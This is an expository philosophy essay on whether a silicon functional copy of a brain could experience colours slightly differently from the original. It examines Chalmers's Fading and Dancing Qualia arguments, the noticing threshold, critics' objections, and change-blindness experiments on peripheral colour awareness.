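# Whether slight differences in experience that have no cognitive effect are an ad hoc posit

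## Qualia, functional copies and the principle that organization fixes experience

Suppose engineers copy a person's brain in silicon, with one chip doing the work of each neuron, and the person and the copy look at the same apple. Both call it red, match it to the same card on a paint chart, and will remember it the same way tomorrow. But the copy experiences a slightly darker red than the person does. Nothing that either of them says, does, judges or remembers reveals this difference, because every process behind these runs in the same pattern in both.

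Much of the modern discussion in philosophy of mind about whether such a difference is possible starts from David Chalmers, who argued in the 1990s that a functional copy of a person would have exactly the same experiences as the original. His arguments are directed at large differences, such as a copy that experiences nothing or one that sees blue where the person sees red. They are harder to apply to a difference of one shade. Chalmers noticed this and set such small differences aside as arbitrary to believe in. To judge whether he can do that, we need to define a few terms and then look at his argument in some detail.

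### Qualia and the noticing threshold

*Qualia* (singular *quale*) are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. This is the broadest of the four uses of the word that Michael Tye distinguishes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, and hardly anyone denies that qualia in this sense exist. Philosophers who deny that qualia exist often mean something narrower, such as properties that are nonphysical, can't be described and can't be misjudged by the person who has them. This report's use of the word doesn't imply any of these features.

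Tye includes being accessible to introspection in the broad meaning of "qualia", where introspection is the kind of attention by which people find out what their own experience is like. This doesn't obviously rule out the darker apple, because the copy can attend to its red just as the person can attend to hers. Neither can access the difference between the two.

Qualia also vary in how specific they are. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, Alex Byrne gives the example of looking at a crimson patch. This experience has one quale that the experience of a vermilion patch lacks, and a more general one that it shares with experiences of vermilion, blood and fire trucks. So the person and the copy in the apple case have the same general red quale and differ only in the specific one.

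Some differences between specific qualia are too slight for a subject to notice. The *noticing threshold* is the smallest difference in experience that an attentive subject can reliably detect. It varies with the test, and is lower when the subject compares two samples side by side than when she compares a sample with a memory. Tye imagines someone who looks at a rose of the exact shade red-17 and later sees samples of red-17 and red-18. She cannot say with any accuracy which sample matches the rose.

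The threshold applies to a single subject, but the apple case involves two, and neither has both experiences to compare. A *small difference* between two such systems is therefore a difference that a single subject who had both experiences could not notice, or one made up of a few steps that small.

### What makes something a functional copy

The *substrate* of a system is the material it consists of, neurons in one case and silicon chips in the other. Its *functional organization* is what the two have in common. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, specifies a functional organization by three things:

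1. a number of components;
2. for each component, a number of possible states;
3. a system of dependency relations, which give the next state of each component from the previous states of all the components and the inputs to the system, and give the outputs from the previous states of the components.

Beyond this, the specification leaves open what the components are. A toy example has two components, A and B, each either on or off. A comes on if B was on a moment ago or if someone is pressing a button. B comes on if A was off. A lamp lights whenever both were on. Two electrical relays could realize this organization, or two clerks passing each other notes.

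A real system has many functional organizations at once, because one can divide it into parts more or less finely. Chalmers remarks that even the two hemispheres of the brain probably realize some simple two-component organization, and sharing that with somebody would mean very little. Two systems giving the same answers doesn't settle much either. Tye points out that two computers can return the same product for every pair of numbers while running quite different programs. Chalmers therefore chooses a level of description fine enough to determine all of a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. He thinks the level of individual neurons is fine enough for the brain, and allows that a coarser level might do.

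The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, because a sleeping twin might share a person's organization in every detail and still not share her experiences. Two systems are *functional isomorphs* if they have the same fine-grained organization and are in corresponding states. The person and the silicon copy in front of the apple are functional isomorphs by stipulation.

Perhaps no silicon system could be a functional isomorph of a conscious brain. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, cites Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao in connection with the hypothesis that only neurons, glia and the like could duplicate what a conscious brain does. This would not refute Chalmers, who claims only that if there are such isomorphs, their experiences match.

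### The sense in which a difference might be possible

Two senses of "possible" matter here. A scenario is *logically* possible if it contains no contradiction. It is *naturally* possible (Chalmers also says "empirically" or "nomologically") if it could occur under the actual laws of nature. For example, a signal that travels faster than light is logically possible but, as far as anyone knows, not naturally possible.

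In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers grants that isomorphs with different experiences are logically possible but holds that they are naturally impossible. In his view, laws connect physical processes with experience, much as laws connect mass with gravitation, and the question is what those laws are like. Being able to imagine the darker apple without contradiction does not show what those laws are, just as being able to conceive of a world without relativity is not evidence against Einstein's theory.

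Nobody can observe another system's experience directly, so Chalmers proposes judging candidate laws about experience partly by simplicity and coherence, as physicists judge theirs, and partly by their fit with what people know from their own case. The complaint that a difference in experience would be "arbitrary" is therefore a claim about which laws are likely, and it leaves open whether the difference is conceivable.

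### Organizational invariance and two challenges to it

Chalmers defends a law he calls the *principle of organizational invariance*: any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to those of that system. The identity must be exact, so a copy whose red is one shade darker would violate the principle, as would a copy with no experience at all. But an argument for the principle might be much better at ruling out the copy with no experience than the copy with the darker red.

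The principle is weaker than *functionalism* about qualia, the view that a quale is a functional role. On that view, to be in pain is to be in whatever state mediates in the right way between bodily damage and withdrawal. Chalmers needs only a reliable link between organization and experience. He calls the result nonreductive functionalism and holds that it is compatible with some forms of physicalism and with the view that experience is something over and above the physical.

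Two older thought experiments against functionalism also threaten the weaker principle. In the first, known as the challenge from *absent qualia*, the isomorph has no qualia. Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, imagines that the government of China gives each of a billion citizens a two-way radio and one simple instruction, and that together they run an artificial body for an hour in just the way a particular human brain would. Block thinks it is at least initially doubtful that there is anything it is like to be this system. Chalmers replies that a hundred billion neurons do give rise to experience, which seems no less odd.

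Block anticipated that reply. People know that they have both brains and qualia, so they have good reason to dismiss any doubt about brains, but they have no such reason in the case of the billion citizens. The designers also built the system to imitate a human being, which explains its winces without assuming that it feels pain. This seems to show that the system's behaviour is poor evidence of experience, but not that experience is absent.

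In the other challenge, *inverted qualia*, the isomorph has experiences, but they differ from the original's. The idea goes back to John Locke, who in 1689 supposed that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, with no way for either to find out. Byrne explains that the human case is less simple than Locke thought, because human colour experience is asymmetrical. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so someone with the two swapped would judge the most vivid "blues" to be lighter than the most vivid "yellows", and a test could detect this. There are also more distinguishable steps between blue and red than between yellow and green. Sydney Shoemaker and Block answered that it is enough to imagine creatures whose colour experience is symmetrical, such as creatures who see only in shades of grey.

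Functional isomorphs make the same judgements by stipulation, so no tester would detect a difference between them. But because blue is darker than yellow, an isomorph with the two swapped would sincerely call blue the darker colour while experiencing it as the lighter, and so would be mistaken about its own experience. A defender of inverted qualia does better with an inversion that preserves all the relations of similarity and lightness. A slight darkening of every colour would disturb hardly any of these relations.

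Small differences in experience between actual people are plausible. Byrne describes a 1968 experiment in which Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 subjects which spectral light looked purely green, with no hint of blue or yellow. The answers ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, so one person's pure green can look distinctly bluish or yellowish to another. But these people pick different lights, and people with normal colour vision differ in the lenses of their eyes and the pigments of their photoreceptors. They are not functional isomorphs, so the principle that organization fixes experience allows their experiences to differ.

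### The Fading Qualia argument

By the 1990s the debate over the two challenges had become an exchange of intuitions. Chalmers tried to break the deadlock by showing that each has a consequence much harder to accept than the challenge itself. He offered this to clarify what someone who rejects the principle has to accept, not as proof.

The argument against absent qualia is a reductio that assumes they are naturally possible and derives something implausible. In *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, Speaks (2018) gives it two premises. The first is that if absent qualia are possible, then fading qualia are possible. The second is that fading qualia are not possible. It follows that absent qualia are not possible.

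Suppose, then, that Chalmers is at a basketball game, experiencing bright uniforms, a roaring crowd and a throbbing headache, while a silicon isomorph of him, called Robot, experiences nothing. One can construct a long series of intermediate systems between the two. In the first, a chip replaces a single neuron, and tiny devices convert the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and convert the chip's output back. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and a digital connection replaces the conversion devices between them. The silicon region grows until no neurons remain. Every system in the series is a functional isomorph of every other.

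Experience has to disappear somewhere along the way, and Chalmers sees two ways this could happen. It might vanish all at once, so that replacing one neuron ends a whole field of vivid experience. Swapping that neuron back and forth would then switch the experience on and off. One could even replace the neuron's parts step by step, until the whole field depended on a few molecules. A law with such a jump would be unlike any known fundamental law, and any particular place for the jump would be arbitrary.

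Otherwise experience fades, and somewhere in the middle of the series is a system, Joe, that is still conscious, but only dimly. Joe sees tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as the mildest twinge, and many shades that Chalmers can tell apart look the same in Joe's experience. Yet Joe is an isomorph, so he still exclaims over the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise.

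John Searle had described a patient in roughly Joe's position, who wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that Joe could not privately know better in this way, because a new belief or a feeling of horror would have to show up in some process in the system, and every process matches the original. So if Joe's experience has faded, he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences, although he is rational, attentive and in good working order. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because in all other cases, conscious beings that can form judgements about their experience get it broadly right unless something has gone wrong with them. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but he attributes this to damage in the way they form beliefs, and Joe has no such damage. He concludes that it is more reasonable to suppose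 that experience does not fade along the series, and hence that Robot is conscious.

The argument's weak point is its reliance on Joe's reports of his own experience. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), observes that the argument has to persuade people who doubt Robot when it claims to have vivid experiences. Joe makes the same claims by way of the same organization, so it is unclear why they should believe him. His error could also have a simple explanation. If the silicon part of his visual system sends the rest of the brain the same signals the neurons did, his introspection will report bright red whether or not any bright red is there. An error of one shade would have the same explanation as his much larger one. Mogensen reports a related complaint from a 2023 book by Block. Joe's introspection is misfiring badly, it is natural to call this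 a malfunction, and Chalmers can deny that it is one only by assuming that organization alone decides what counts as a malfunction.

Mogensen's own reply does not involve Joe. If a vivid experience is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, and it is vague how much silicon a thing can contain and still be a brain, then it is indeterminate whether the systems in the middle have the original vivid experience. They definitely have no other experience, such as a dim one. The reply depends on two disputed assumptions, that consciousness can have borderline cases and that its parts cannot survive apart from the whole.

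These objections make Chalmers's argument less effective than he wanted against someone who already suspects that the substrate matters. The argument is still appealing because Joe would be so badly wrong about his own experience.

Inverted qualia don't raise the same problem, as Chalmers points out. If the silicon system at the far end sees blue where the person sees red, the systems in between may have intermediate experiences, and none of them need be badly mistaken. When they claim to see a distinction, there is one in their experience, and when they claim that a colour is intense, it is. Their "red" differs from the original's, but that was already true of the system at the far end. The apple case is even clearer, because if the complete silicon copy is off by only one shade, each system before it can be off by less, and none is mistaken in the way Joe is. To argue that isomorphs have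 the same experiences, and not merely some experience, Chalmers needs a second thought experiment, in which a switch exchanges a neural circuit for a silicon one within a single head.

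## The circuit-switching argument and the small differences it leaves open

Chalmers calls the thought experiment with the switch *Dancing Qualia*. Like the Fading Qualia argument, it is a reductio, but of the assumption that two functional isomorphs could have different experiences. He first develops it for a large difference, between red and blue, and then turns to slight differences. *The Conscious Mind* (Chalmers 1996) repeats the argument of the 1995 paper almost word for word, but a few of the changes concern slight differences.

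### From the replacement series to the switch

Suppose Chalmers experiences red when he looks at an apple, while his silicon isomorph experiences blue. As before, a series of systems connects the two, each with more silicon than the last. This time it doesn't matter whether experience changes smoothly along the series or in jumps. Take the two ends and the stages at which chips have replaced 10 percent of the brain, 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent. That makes eleven systems and ten steps. Red and blue are too far apart for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so at least one step involves a difference that a single subject would notice if she had both experiences.

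For illustration, the systems on either side of that step can be Chalmers himself and someone called Bill. They differ physically in one circuit, which makes up at most a tenth of the brain and consists of neurons in Chalmers and chips in Bill. Their experiences also differ noticeably. To make the difference vivid, Chalmers supposes that Bill sees blue.

Now surgeons install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup. It receives the same inputs as the neural circuit, so its state stays in step with that circuit's, but its outputs aren't connected to anything. A switch determines which circuit drives the rest of the brain. Before anyone flips it, Chalmers presumably still sees red, because the backup influences nothing. After the flip, the silicon circuit takes over and the neural one is idle. He is now the same as Bill except for the idle tissue, which the surgeons could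 even destroy. So he should have Bill's experience, and the apple should change from red to blue for him. If someone flips the switch back and forth, his experience should alternate between red and blue.

But he notices nothing, because the two circuits do the same job and everything downstream continues as it would have without the flip. He doesn't jump or exclaim, and no process in him could count as a new belief that his colours have just changed. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational person could pay full attention to such a change and be unable to notice it, so he concludes that isomorphs do not differ in this way.

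It matters that both experiences occur in the same person. *Let's Dance!* (van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima 1998) rejects the argument but explains this point well. Someone who had always seen blue where others see red might have judgements that fit his experience perfectly, since it is hard to characterize a single colour experience by itself. But he should still be able to tell whether two of his colour experiences are alike, and the switch is supposed to give him two to compare.

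Chalmers adds that if qualia can dance, they may already be dancing in everyone. The molecules in a brain constantly change while its neurons go on doing the same job, and natural selection would not stabilize anything that makes no difference to function. He thinks people dismiss this worry because they accept that they can notice significant changes in their experience. That principle doesn't cover slight changes, so it would still hold if someone's experience of red drifted from moment to moment by less than she could detect.

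The book also takes up an objection from Terry Horgan, which helps to show how much the argument depends on the two circuits being exact functional matches. Suppose surgeons rewire the inputs to the central areas of a brain so that blue light has the effects there that red light used to have, and rewire the outputs so that behaviour stays the same. The subject's experience would almost certainly switch from red to blue, and flipping the arrangement back and forth would make his qualia dance. So perhaps dancing qualia are not so strange. Chalmers replies that the outputs, which include retrieved memories and instructions to muscles, are too various for any simple rewiring. Working out the right "blue output" would probably take a simulation of the whole central area, and the simulation would then be causing the behaviour. The rewiring also preserves only behaviour. The central areas are in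 a different state, so the subject has room for new beliefs and might feel that a puppeteer was interfering with his actions. In the original experiment, by contrast, everything outside the exchanged circuit goes on as it would have without the exchange.

In both versions, Chalmers considers Dancing Qualia the more convincing of his two arguments, even against absent qualia. Mogensen reports that Chalmers reversed this ranking in a 2010 book. The reversal is awkward where small differences are concerned, because the Fading Qualia argument has no bearing on them. Any support Chalmers's thought experiments give to the claim that isomorphs have *exactly* the same experiences must therefore come from Dancing Qualia.

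### How much difference the steps can hide

Chalmers supposes that Bill sees blue, but says the argument would still work if Bill's experience were closer to Chalmers's own. This is true only if the difference remains noticeable. If the two ends of the series differ by a shade or so, neighbouring stages may differ by less than anyone could detect. In that case, it is unsurprising that the subject fails to notice the flip, so no absurdity follows.

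A little arithmetic shows how far this goes. Let *t* be the noticing threshold, *n* the number of steps in the series, and *d*₁ to *d*ₙ the differences in experience at each step. If every step stays below the threshold, then

difference between the two ends ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ < *n* × *t*.

Conversely, if the ends differ by *n* × *t* or more, at least one step must reach the threshold, and the switch goes there. So if changes that reach the threshold cannot go unnoticed, isomorphs must differ by less than *n* × *t*. The argument does not rule out a smaller difference spread evenly over the steps.

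In Chalmers's own example, there may be nine intermediate shades between a dark red and a slightly darker one, with no two neighbouring shades distinguishable. We can number the eleven shades from 0 to 10 and suppose that the person sees shade 0, the complete silicon copy sees shade 10, and each stage in between is one shade further along. Exchanging any one of the ten circuits then moves the subject by a single shade, say from 3 to 4, and nobody would expect her to notice. But the total difference may be noticeable. If each step is nine-tenths of the threshold for noticing a difference, the two ends differ by nine thresholds, and a single subject who saw both shades side by side could easily tell them apart.

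Swapping more of the brain at each step would make more differences noticeable. The figure of one-tenth isn't essential, but Chalmers keeps it low because of personal identity. If the switch exchanged half the brain, one might reasonably say that flipping it created a new person, whose failure to notice a change would be no surprise. He thinks that 20 or perhaps 25 percent might be safe, which would shorten the series to five or four steps. The nine-threshold difference would then be noticeable, at 1.8 thresholds per step over five steps or 2.25 over four. A three-threshold difference would still go unnoticed, at 0.6 or 0.75 of a threshold per step.

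Finally, Chalmers questions whether experience depends equally on all parts of the brain. If colour experience depends largely on a small area of the visual cortex, the switch can exchange that whole area at once. The exchange then takes only one step, and the argument works against "even the mildest noticeable qualia inversion".

| Largest swap | Steps | Differences that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
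| One-tenth of the brain | 10 | Less than 10*t* |
| One-fifth of the brain | 5 | Less than 5*t* |
| One-quarter of the brain | 4 | Less than 4*t* |
| The whole area on which colour experience depends | 1 | Less than *t* |

Chalmers doesn't need the whole difference to come from one small area. Suppose that a single permissible swap produces half of the total difference, with the other half scattered over the rest of the brain. That swap stays below the threshold *t* only if the total is less than 2*t*, however many other steps there are. In general, the total must be less than *t* divided by the largest share of it that one swap can produce. The worst case for Chalmers is a difference spread evenly over the whole brain, which is a fairly special case.

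No choice of circuit can bring the limit below *t*, though, because a series has at least one step. An easier test might lower *t* itself. For example, the switch might exchange only the tissue that serves the left half of the visual field while the subject looks at a uniform red wall. If silicon darkens red, the left half of the wall should now look darker than the right, and she could compare them without relying on memory. But this test has a threshold too, and she could not be expected to notice a difference below it.

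### Adding up differences, staying the same person, and local areas

The limit of *n* × *t* assumes that differences between experiences behave like distances, in that the direct distance between two experiences is never greater than the length of a path between them through other experiences. If the threshold varies along the series, *t* must be its highest value. The actual difference between the ends may be much smaller than the limit, since the steps can go in different directions. For example, a series in which red grows a little darker and then a little lighter could end where it began.

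If distances did not behave like this, ten unnoticeable steps might lead from red to blue, and Chalmers's argument would then fail for large differences too. He treats it as obvious that ten such steps can't lead that far. In a paragraph added for the book, he accepts that unnoticeable differences exist and estimates that ten of them would at most lead from one shade of red to "a subtly different shade of the same color". This judgement about how finely humans discriminate colours seems safe.

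The assumption that the subject stays the same person is more controversial. Chalmers worries about it only when the swap is large, but van Heuveln and colleagues question it even when a single circuit is swapped. They describe a man, Bob, with a switch between his own visual cortex and a silicon duplicate. The whole system is called CarboBob when the original cortex is connected and SiliBob when the duplicate is. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob a blue one. Chalmers describes this as one man whose experience changes, but one could also describe it as two subjects who take turns using the same body. In that case, the two subjects have different experiences, but it doesn't follow that either of them experiences a change.

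They don't insist that there are two people. They think it is as reasonable to identify a person by physical realization as by functional organization, and that an argument relying on either choice begs the question. If people were identified very strictly by physical realization, every swap would produce a new subject. No swap would then be small enough for Chalmers's purposes, and his argument would not rule out any difference in experience, even one as large as that between red and blue.

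Counting persons this strictly is hard to defend, since ordinary brains replace their own matter all the time, and nobody concludes that this creates a new person every few minutes. If a surgeon replaced someone's visual cortex with a prosthesis, most people would say that the same patient woke up. This favours Chalmers on who the subject is, but it does not settle whether that subject would be able to notice the change. The distinction between a change of experience and an experience of change still holds however one counts persons.

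The reduction to a single step depends on colour experience being local, and the evidence for that is mixed. Mogensen cites evidence from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene that conscious experience in humans involves synchronized activity across widely distributed populations of neurons. Other researchers, including Victor Lamme and Ned Block, dispute that such global activity is needed. If the global theories are right, how red looks might depend on what the whole network is made of, and exchanging one patch of visual cortex might produce only part of the difference. The limit would then lie somewhere between *t* and 4*t* or 5*t*, depending on how large that part was.

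The local theories may not help Chalmers much either. Mogensen thinks they give some reason to doubt what the Fading Qualia argument assumes about people's knowledge of their own experience. If activity in one visual area is enough for an experience, the experience might occur without affecting the processes by which the subject judges what it is like. Chalmers would then get a tighter limit from local theories but find it harder to explain why an unnoticed change is absurd.

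### The four gaps

Slight differences are one of four gaps that Chalmers himself finds in the argument:

1. *Mild inversion.* The experiences of two isomorphs might differ by less than the limit just described.
2. *Unattended experience.* Colours might change at the fringes of the visual field, where the subject isn't attending, without her noticing.
3. *Speed.* An isomorph that runs much faster or slower than the original might have different experiences because of its speed.
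4. *History.* Two physically identical systems might have different experiences because of their different pasts.

He dismisses mild inversion as arbitrary and inversion of unattended experience as theoretically unsatisfying. On speed and history he has more specific replies.

The gap about speed arises because functional organization, as Chalmers defines it, includes which states follow which but not how quickly. A silicon copy that went through the same states a thousand times faster would still count as an isomorph, but surgeons could not put one of its circuits into a human head and expect the brain to function normally. Chalmers replies by running the thought experiment on a slowed-down version of the copy. If the argument works there, the slowed-down copy has the same experiences as the person, and the only remaining possibility is that speeding it up again changes them. He says it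 would be quite arbitrary if a change in speed could invert qualia when nothing else could.

The circuit-switching argument can't be applied to differences in experience that depend only on a person's history. Chalmers imagines that he would experience green if he had been born in the Southern Hemisphere, while a physical twin born in the Northern Hemisphere experiences red. A switch can't exchange one past for another, so it can't make experience alternate between the two colors. He grants that people's pasts affect their qualia by shaping their brains. But the twins' brains are the same, so a distant event would have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the brain or its surroundings. He compares this to a "nonlocal" effect and sees little reason to believe in it.

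Some philosophers have nevertheless held that history matters in this way. In a note to his book, Chalmers describes Fred Dretske's view that a system has experiences only if the relevant processes have the right history of selection. Chalmers can still use the Fading Qualia argument against the possibility of a physical twin with no experience at all, because he thinks that history can vary along the argument's series of systems. He cannot use it against the possibility of a twin whose red is one shade darker, since the systems in the middle of the series would not be badly wrong about anything.

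The book also replies that there is little attraction in the idea that only speed and history make a difference to qualia, once all other changes that preserve organization have been shown to preserve qualia. This is reasonable for a change from red to blue, but much less effective for a change of one shade, because the other changes have not been shown to preserve qualia that precisely. If silicon might darken red by less than the threshold, a similar effect of speed would not be a lone exception, and there is no special reason to exclude it.

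### What changed between 1995 and 1996, and what remains open

The most interesting change in wording is that, in the book, Chalmers no longer says we could accept mild inversion. In the 1995 paper he calls the possibility of a mild mismatch between organization and experience unthreatening and says, "If we wished, we could accept it", because the differences would be too slight to be interesting. He then says it is more likely that the world simply isn't like that. In the book he says that he has "at best" left open an "extremely mild" mismatch, that this might seem too slight to be interesting, and that it leads to an unattractive position in any case. He admits in both versions that he can't rule it out.

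The 1995 version would let Chalmers retreat to a weaker principle, that isomorphs have nearly the same experiences rather than qualitatively identical ones. The version without this offer keeps the exact principle, but it relies on the charge of arbitrariness, not the circuit-switching argument, to rule out small differences. Chalmers doesn't explain the revision, which may only be a matter of presentation, since his reasons for doubting small differences hardly change.

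Suppose that attentive subjects can notice any change above the threshold, that the person survives the flip, and that colour experience depends on an area small enough to exchange at once, as the argument assumes. The argument still doesn't rule out that two isomorphs with the same speed and history differ in any colour they attend to, as long as the difference is less than *t*. The copy's red could therefore be very slightly darker. If colour and pain depend on different areas, the same copy might also have a very slightly duller headache, unless several unnoticeable changes together would make a noticeable one. If colour experience instead depends evenly on the whole brain, the limit rises to four or five times the threshold, or to ten times if only a tenth of the brain can change at a time. A person who could see both the original's red and the copy's might then easily tell which was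 darker.

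## Whether a change in one's own experience could escape attention and memory

The circuit-switching argument relies on the premise that a rational person who is paying attention notices any significant change in her own experience. Chalmers doesn't extend this premise to a change of one shade. But critics have attacked it even for large changes, and their attacks help to show what it would take for someone to miss a change in her experience. She might miss it for two very different reasons: she was thinking about something else, or nothing in her could register it.

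### Four grades of unavailability

When someone can't tell that her experience has changed, the change may be unavailable to her in any of four ways:

1. *Not noticed.* Her attention is elsewhere, but she would notice the change immediately if someone pointed it out.
2. *Noticeable only with effort.* She has to know what to look for, concentrate or practise. A beginner may taste no difference between two wines that she can tell apart after a month of training.
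3. *Below threshold.* The change is smaller than the noticing threshold, so she can't reliably detect it however hard she tries.
4. *Inaccessible in principle.* No attention, training or repeated testing could bring the change to bear on her judgements, because her functional organization is the same either way.

These grades do not depend on the size of the change. A change from red to blue between functional isomorphs is just as inaccessible as a change of one shade, because in both cases the rest of the brain receives the same signals it would have received anyway. By contrast, an ordinary change below the threshold, such as a lamp dimming very slightly, slightly alters the signals the eye sends to the brain, and over many trials the subject's guesses may be right a little more often than chance.

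A one-shade change caused by flipping Chalmers's switch is therefore both too small to notice and inaccessible in principle. Its small size is only one of two explanations for why the subject misses it, since she would also have missed a change a hundred times as large. So the fact that people miss small changes in everyday life doesn't by itself show that the silicon case is ordinary.

### Mistakes about one's own experience

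Eric Schwitzgebel thinks it is not absurd for someone to miss even a large change in their own experience. On his reading, both of Chalmers's thought experiments depend on a certain kind of introspective mistake being implausible, and he argues that people make equally bad mistakes in ordinary life.

One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a disagreement about how much people experience at any moment. Some people report a wide visual field full of precise detail, along with sounds, the pressure of their shoes and much else. Others report that they experience only one or a few things at a time, and nothing of their feet while they are looking at something. Schwitzgebel argues that the disagreement is more than verbal, and that people's experiences do not differ so radically. If so, at least one side is badly wrong about its own experience. He suggests that someone who checks whether she can feel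 her feet may create the feeling by checking, and then conclude that it was there all along, like a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on.

Schwitzgebel also appeals to *change blindness*, the failure to notice substantial changes in a scene. For example, after a brief interruption, people sometimes fail to notice that someone else has replaced the person they were talking to. He admits that such cases involve a missed change in *experience* only if experience is fairly rich. Many of them also depend on inattention, although it is hard to say that someone in a conversation isn't attending to the other person.

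Last, Schwitzgebel supposes, as a deliberate simplification, that an introspection module near the front of the brain receives its input from the visual cortex at the back. Someone then changes the back of the brain so that visual experience is radically different but the input to the front is exactly the same. It would not be at all surprising if introspection missed the difference. He compares this to the sceptical scenario of a brain in a vat, which cannot use its senses to find out where it is because a computer sends it the same signals that a real environment would.

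A defender of Chalmers can reply that change blindness is a poor comparison. Someone who misses a change in a scene could have accessed it, and other people do notice it. In terms of the four grades, Schwitzgebel's everyday examples concern changes that people do not notice or notice only with effort, while the silicon case requires a change that is inaccessible in principle, which seems absurd to the defender. Schwitzgebel answers that he sees nothing implausible about such a change, because the thought experiment is rigged to conceal changes that people are normally sensitive to.

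The reply seems right about change blindness, but it doesn't answer the point about the introspection module, which doesn't depend on any precedent. If introspection is a causal process with its own inputs, as vision is, that point explains why the subject would fail to notice the change. Chalmers's defender would have to say that experience and judgements about it are too closely connected for one to change without the other. This is a substantial claim about introspection, which the thought experiment assumes more than it supports.

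The reply would also rule out small differences in experience. If a difference is absurd simply because nobody could access it, its size is irrelevant, and a darkening by one shade is as absurd as a change from red to blue. This rules out small differences more directly than anything in Chalmers's own argument, which finds an absurdity only where the change is significant. But such a general principle seems hard to support. The changes in experience that people notice in everyday life also affect the rest of the brain. Their success in noticing these changes provides little evidence about changes that have no such effects, especially those too slight for anyone to expect to notice.

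### Missing colour at the edge of vision

Some experiments have tested how much of their visual experience people can be wrong about. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) put 160 people in virtual-reality headsets and asked them only to naturally explore filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal or dancers in a street. The first four scenes were normal and lasted 20 seconds each. The fifth, the critical one, was in full colour for the first 7 seconds. Over the next 5 seconds, colour faded from everything except a disc, which eye trackers in the headset kept centred on the person's gaze. Everything outside the disc stayed black and white for the last 8 seconds.

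The experimenters then asked a series of questions, from whether anything had seemed strange to whether anything had been different about the colours. They counted people as unaware only if they answered no to every question and confirmed this after seeing the effect again with an explanation. There were 40 people for each size of disc:

| Radius of the coloured disc | Share who did not notice |
|---|---|
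| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

At arm's length, a disc with a radius of 10° measures about 10 centimetres from centre to edge. It covers less than 5 percent of the visual field, yet nearly a third of the people who were shown colour only within a disc of this size did not notice the loss of colour elsewhere. Once the experimenters pointed it out, every participant saw it clearly, and those who had missed it were astonished. The loss was therefore noticeable even to people who had not noticed it.

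In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues asked 20 people who already knew about the effect to press a button whenever they noticed colour disappear. The colour faded over 4 seconds, was absent for 1 second and returned over 2 seconds. In 40 percent of the trials nothing happened, to catch people who pressed the button anyway. The experimenters adjusted the size of the disc after each response to find the radius at which people detected the loss half the time, which averaged about 37.5°. So people who were searching could often detect a loss of colour that most of the unsuspecting people in the first experiment had missed, which makes it noticeable with effort. Beyond roughly 37.5°, the loss was below their threshold for that test. The headset displayed the scene only out to about 45° from its centre, so the band in which colour could disappear completely without their noticing was fairly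 narrow.

It is less clear that anyone in these experiments missed a change in her *experience*. There are several possibilities:

- The edges of a person's visual field looked colourful to her and then looked grey, and she did not notice the change.
- The edges never looked very colourful to her, so there was little change to notice, and she was wrong to think that she had been seeing colour everywhere.
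- Her brain filled in the missing colours, so her experience stayed colourful and she was right about it.
- She was aware of the grey and had forgotten it by the time the experimenters asked.

Cohen and colleagues concede that an experiment that relies on later reports may be logically unable to distinguish a failure of awareness from a failure of memory or access. They favour a failure of awareness, since it would be surprising if people saw nearly all the colour vanish from their surroundings and immediately forgot it. They also conclude that the impression of a richly coloured visual world is largely incorrect. This supports Schwitzgebel's claim that ordinary people are badly wrong about how rich their experience is. It gives less support to his claim that they miss large changes in it, because on this interpretation people never experienced much of the colour that was removed.

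Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, found that people were worse at judging how varied a set of colours was when it appeared in a part of the periphery they were paying little attention to. But their confidence ratings showed that they knew they were doing worse there. People are therefore not always wrong about their peripheral vision, and they may be more accurate about a specific judgement they have just made than about whether the whole scene is in colour.

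Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, asked whether memory of a familiar place affects what people notice. Twelve people studied five scenes in virtual reality. Before the critical view, six of them saw a neighbouring part of the same scene, and the other six saw a plain grey image. A third of the first group noticed that colour was missing outside a central disc, and none of the second did. If each person had a single critical trial, as the design suggests, only two people noticed. Both would be in the first group by chance about 23 percent of the time, so the result is at most suggestive. If the result held up, it would mean that people notice a missing colour partly by comparing what they see with what they remember.

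No experiment of this sort could demonstrate a change that is inaccessible in principle. The researchers know the picture changed because they changed it, and they know people could have noticed because some did. The findings do seem to weaken Chalmers's premise for large changes outside attention. But he restricts the premise to changes the subject is attending to, and in his thought experiment she is staring at an apple. The findings are hardly needed to show that she could miss a one-shade change in the apple, since nobody supposes that attention makes people sensitive to arbitrarily small changes.

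### A change of experience and an experience of change

Van Heuveln and colleagues defend the possibility of large differences in another way. They agree that it would be very implausible for someone to experience dancing colours and report nothing, but they deny that flipping the switch produces such a person. They say Chalmers equivocates when he moves from the claim that experience *changes* when the switch flips to the claim that someone *experiences a change*. The system with the neural cortex has a red experience, and the system with the silicon cortex then has a blue one. This leaves open whether the second system also experiences a transition from red to blue.

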